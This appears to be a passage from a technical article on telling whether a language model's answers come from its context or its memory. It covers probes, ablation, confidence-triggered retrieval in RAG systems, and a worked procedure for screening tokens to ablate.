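Probes can identify whether an answer came from the passage or from memory more accurately than classifiers given only the text. Brink and colleagues first tested which facts a model could recall. They removed the relevant name from passages about those facts, so the model had to supply it from memory, and left the name in for facts the model couldn't recall. A linear probe on the activations at the first generated token distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68.

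The probe did worse, at 0.72, when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage. When either memory or the passage could have supplied the answer, it classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Nobody can check that figure without an intervention, and the experiment by Abbas and colleagues suggests that deleting the passage could give a very different result from replacing the answer in it. Each model also needs its own probe.

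The source of an answer is harder to identify when the document was in the training data, because the model could produce matching text without having the document in context. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared activations with and without a passage to estimate whether the model had seen it in training. Their method had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for scores based on the passage's token probabilities. The researchers stress that this doesn't identify the source of a particular answer. Their "unseen" passages date from after February 2018, and models released in 2024 may well have trained on them, so the method may partly detect the age of the text.

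Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, assessed the correctness of an answer separately from the quality of its context. To predict correctness, they trained a classifier on entropy, token ranks and similar features from every layer. To judge context, they used a score that rises when the output resembles the parts of the passage the model attended to, and falls when the layers thought to store facts contribute more. They counted how often the score was higher with a correct passage than with a false or irrelevant one. The table gives averages over six models for the first row and four for the others, all on trivia questions.

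| | Internal signals | Stated confidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 76.5% | 65.7–69.4% | 63.0% (always guessing the commoner outcome) |
| Correct passage above a false one | 79.2% | 19.9–21.4% | 50% |
| Correct passage above an irrelevant one | 84.3% | 65.9–78.6% | 50% |

Stated confidence looks far worse than chance in the second row, but this may be partly due to ties. The score has to be strictly higher with the correct passage, so a model that states 95 with both passages counts as wrong. Internal scores rarely tie. This comparison is also hard to use in practice, because an auditor usually has one passage and no correct version to compare it with.

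In the first row, the most useful features were the entropy and the chosen token's surprise at the final layer, which are ordinary token confidence scores. Confidence therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, even though it can't show where the answer came from.

For an audit, ablation is the better choice. Removing the document and replacing the disputed value take two extra runs per answer, which is practical for a small number of answers. Asking the model what it relied on takes less compute, but its reports are often wrong. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that models' reports of their source depend on state cached while they answered, but the experiments don't establish that the reports are generally accurate.

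### Deciding when to retrieve more text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Searching every time is slow and can bring in misleading text, so many systems search only when the model's confidence is low.

Suppose a model gives 4, 5 and 6 o'clock equal probability as a museum's closing time. Its entropy is 1.10 nats, so a document could help a lot. But this low confidence can't show that the model used a document, because the program hasn't added one yet. The program may then retrieve a page about another museum, which could leave the prediction unchanged or make the model confident of the wrong time. High confidence isn't reliable either, because the opening hours the model learned may have changed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that retrieval can add uncertainty as well as reduce it.

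The early systems used token probabilities directly. In 2023, FLARE had the model draft its next sentence. If any token's probability fell below a threshold, FLARE ran a search with a query built from the draft. In 2024, DRAGIN combined token uncertainty with attention.

A rule that reacts to any single token is easily triggered. If each token has a 5% chance of falling below the confidence threshold, independently of the others, 64% of 20-token sentences will trigger a search. Some of those tokens will fall below it only because the probability is split between synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". The search can also come too late. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows DRAGIN searching after the model has written wrong tokens, and proposes tracking the trend in uncertainty instead. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) does not use the model's confidence, on the grounds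 that confidence thresholds have no clear meaning. It searches when a question mentions names that were rare in the training data, or when an answer links names that never appeared together there.

More recent results favor confidence signals trained for the purpose. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares methods on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model answers once, may search once, and then answers again. Two trained signals, a stated confidence score and a special marker for uncertainty, beat FLARE and DRAGIN, although those searched far more often. The same model did poorly when merely prompted for a score or a marker. The stated score was better than the marker for deciding whether a question needed a search.

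A confidence signal used to decide when to search doesn't have to be calibrated. If a system can search for only a fifth of its questions, it just needs to rank them, and a model that always overstates its confidence by 20 points could still rank them perfectly. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) therefore measures ranking and calibration separately in tests of stated confidence across several providers' models. The exact threshold for searching may not matter much either. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), searching less often lowered performance only slightly.

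All these studies evaluate a trigger by the quality of the answers and the resources used for searching. A trigger can do well on both without measuring how much the model relies on text already in the prompt.

*EntropyLong* adds the missing check. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, used entropy to build training data for long-context models, so their method isn't a live search system. It has four steps:

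1. Find positions where the next-token entropy is more than two standard deviations above the document's average.
2. Use the 16 words on either side of each position to search for related text.
3. Put each result in front of the document and run the model again.
4. Keep the result only if entropy at that position falls by more than 40%.

With these settings, they report 292 selected positions and 46 verified dependencies, so most of the places where the model was uncertain yielded no text that passed the test. Training on verified text gave an average score of 87.37 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, compared with 85.82 without verification.

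A fall in entropy of more than 40% shows that the added text changed the prediction. But the test misses text that changes which word is likely while leaving the entropy the same, as happened in the third of the four quiz cases. A false passage can also lower entropy as well as a true one, so the test doesn't show whether the text is true. A live system couldn't copy the search step exactly, because half of each query comes from words after the position.

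### Choosing which tokens to ablate

*EntropyLong* uses confidence to pick candidates and a second run to confirm them. A researcher could do the same with ablation by testing only the tokens that a confidence score flags. This saves a lot of computation if the flagged tokens include most of the context-reliant ones.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and full ablation would show that 100 of them rely on distant context. A rule based on confidence flags 300 tokens, including 40 of those 100.

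| | Context-reliant | Not context-reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule catches 40% of the context-reliant tokens (its recall), and 13.3% of the tokens it flags are context-reliant (its precision). The base rate is 10%, so flagging 300 tokens at random would catch about 30 context-reliant tokens. The rule also flags 300 tokens, of which 40 are context-reliant, and it misses another 60.

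The relationship between being flagged and being context-reliant is still statistically significant. The correlation is 0.07, and the p-value would be about 0.02 if the tokens were independent. In a sample of 10,000 tokens with the same proportions, the p-value would be below one in a billion. A larger sample would give stronger evidence that the relationship exists, but the rule would still miss 60% of the tokens it was meant to find.

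Even a much stronger correlation would make confidence only of limited use for finding the tokens with the largest KL shifts. Suppose confidence and the log of the KL shift are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Flagging the 300 most confident tokens would then catch about 65 of the 100 with the largest shifts. Catching 95 would require flagging about 720, which would save little computation. The weak correlations within groups in the earlier studies suggest that 0.5 would be optimistic.

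A short ablation makes a better screen than confidence. Vakilian and colleagues kept only the last 32 tokens and set a threshold of 0.6 on the Jensen-Shannon distance. This caught 80–90% of the cases that needed longer context and wrongly flagged fewer than 5–10% of the others. If those rates held for the invented text, the check would catch about 85 of the 100 tokens with at most 90 false alarms, so its precision would be at least about 49%. Some of this agreement is expected because the labels also came from comparing short and long contexts.

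The definition of a context-reliant token can also favor confidence. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) counts a token only if the full text lowers its surprise by more than 2 nats compared with a window of about 4,000 tokens, which makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The token's surprise with the full text must also be below 2 nats, a probability above 0.135. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.10 becomes a hundred times as likely but doesn't count. The second condition makes sense for picking out tokens that a model predicts well, but it makes the label depend partly on confidence. A study that used this label to test whether confidence predicts reliance would therefore get a positive result partly by definition.

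Some kind of screen is unavoidable on very large collections. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, used a similar label to select training documents from a pool of 3 million, each at least 128,000 tokens long. Scoring the full span would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so they scored only the first half, which cut the time per document from 16.55 to 7.25 seconds. On a subset that they also scored in full, full scoring confirmed 76–92% of the documents that the shortcut selected. This precision figure doesn't show how many good documents the shortcut missed, but that hardly mattered for their purpose, because models trained on either selection performed about equally well.

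Confidence can still help choose which tokens to ablate, as long as the sample includes unflagged tokens. With a budget of 300 ablations, a researcher could test 150 of the 300 flagged tokens and 150 of the 700 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. On average, this would find 20 context-reliant tokens in the first group and about 13 in the second. Each tested token represents 2 tokens in the flagged group and about 4.7 in the unflagged group, so the estimated total is about 100, which matches the true number. Testing only the 300 flagged tokens would have found 40 context-reliant tokens and given no evidence of the other 60.

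### A decision procedure

Whether confidence is good enough for a particular job is something to test on that job's own text:

1. Specify the ablation, the size of shift that counts as reliance, and the share of context-reliant tokens that the screen may miss. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Ablate a random sample of tokens from text of the same kind, whatever their confidence.
3. Use some of the documents to choose the confidence score, its threshold and whether to flag high or low values.
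4. Apply that rule unchanged to the remaining documents. Compute its recall and precision, and compare them with random selection and with a short-window check.
5. Use the rule only if the confidence interval for its miss rate lies below the limit from step 1.
6. Keep ablating a small random sample of unflagged tokens, and repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or decoding.

The acceptable miss rate in step 1 depends on the use. Someone collecting examples of long-range dependence can miss most of them and should care about precision. Someone checking whether a medical summary used the patient's records may not be able to accept any misses, and would then have to ablate everything.

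Step 5 can require hundreds of ablated tokens. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule misses fewer than 10% of context-reliant tokens requires at least 29 such tokens from the held-out documents, and the rule has to catch all of them. If a tenth of tokens are context-reliant, finding 29 takes about 290 ablated tokens, and if only 3% are, it takes nearly 1,000. Even one miss raises the required number, as does the fact that tokens from the same document are related. Detecting a bad rule takes much less data. In the invented example, 60 misses out of 100 give an interval of roughly 50% to 70% for the miss rate, which would rule out almost any use.

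The repeat tests in step 6 matter because a threshold can stop working even when reliance stays the same. A new prompt or temperature can considerably change the token confidence of the same answer, so a rule that flags every token above 0.6 might flag far more tokens or far fewer. Decoding settings that remove unlikely tokens can also make the KL shift infinite if the researcher computes it after those tokens are removed. Some changes happen without notice, such as when a provider updates a model under the same name, and the regular sample of unflagged tokens may be the only way to detect them.
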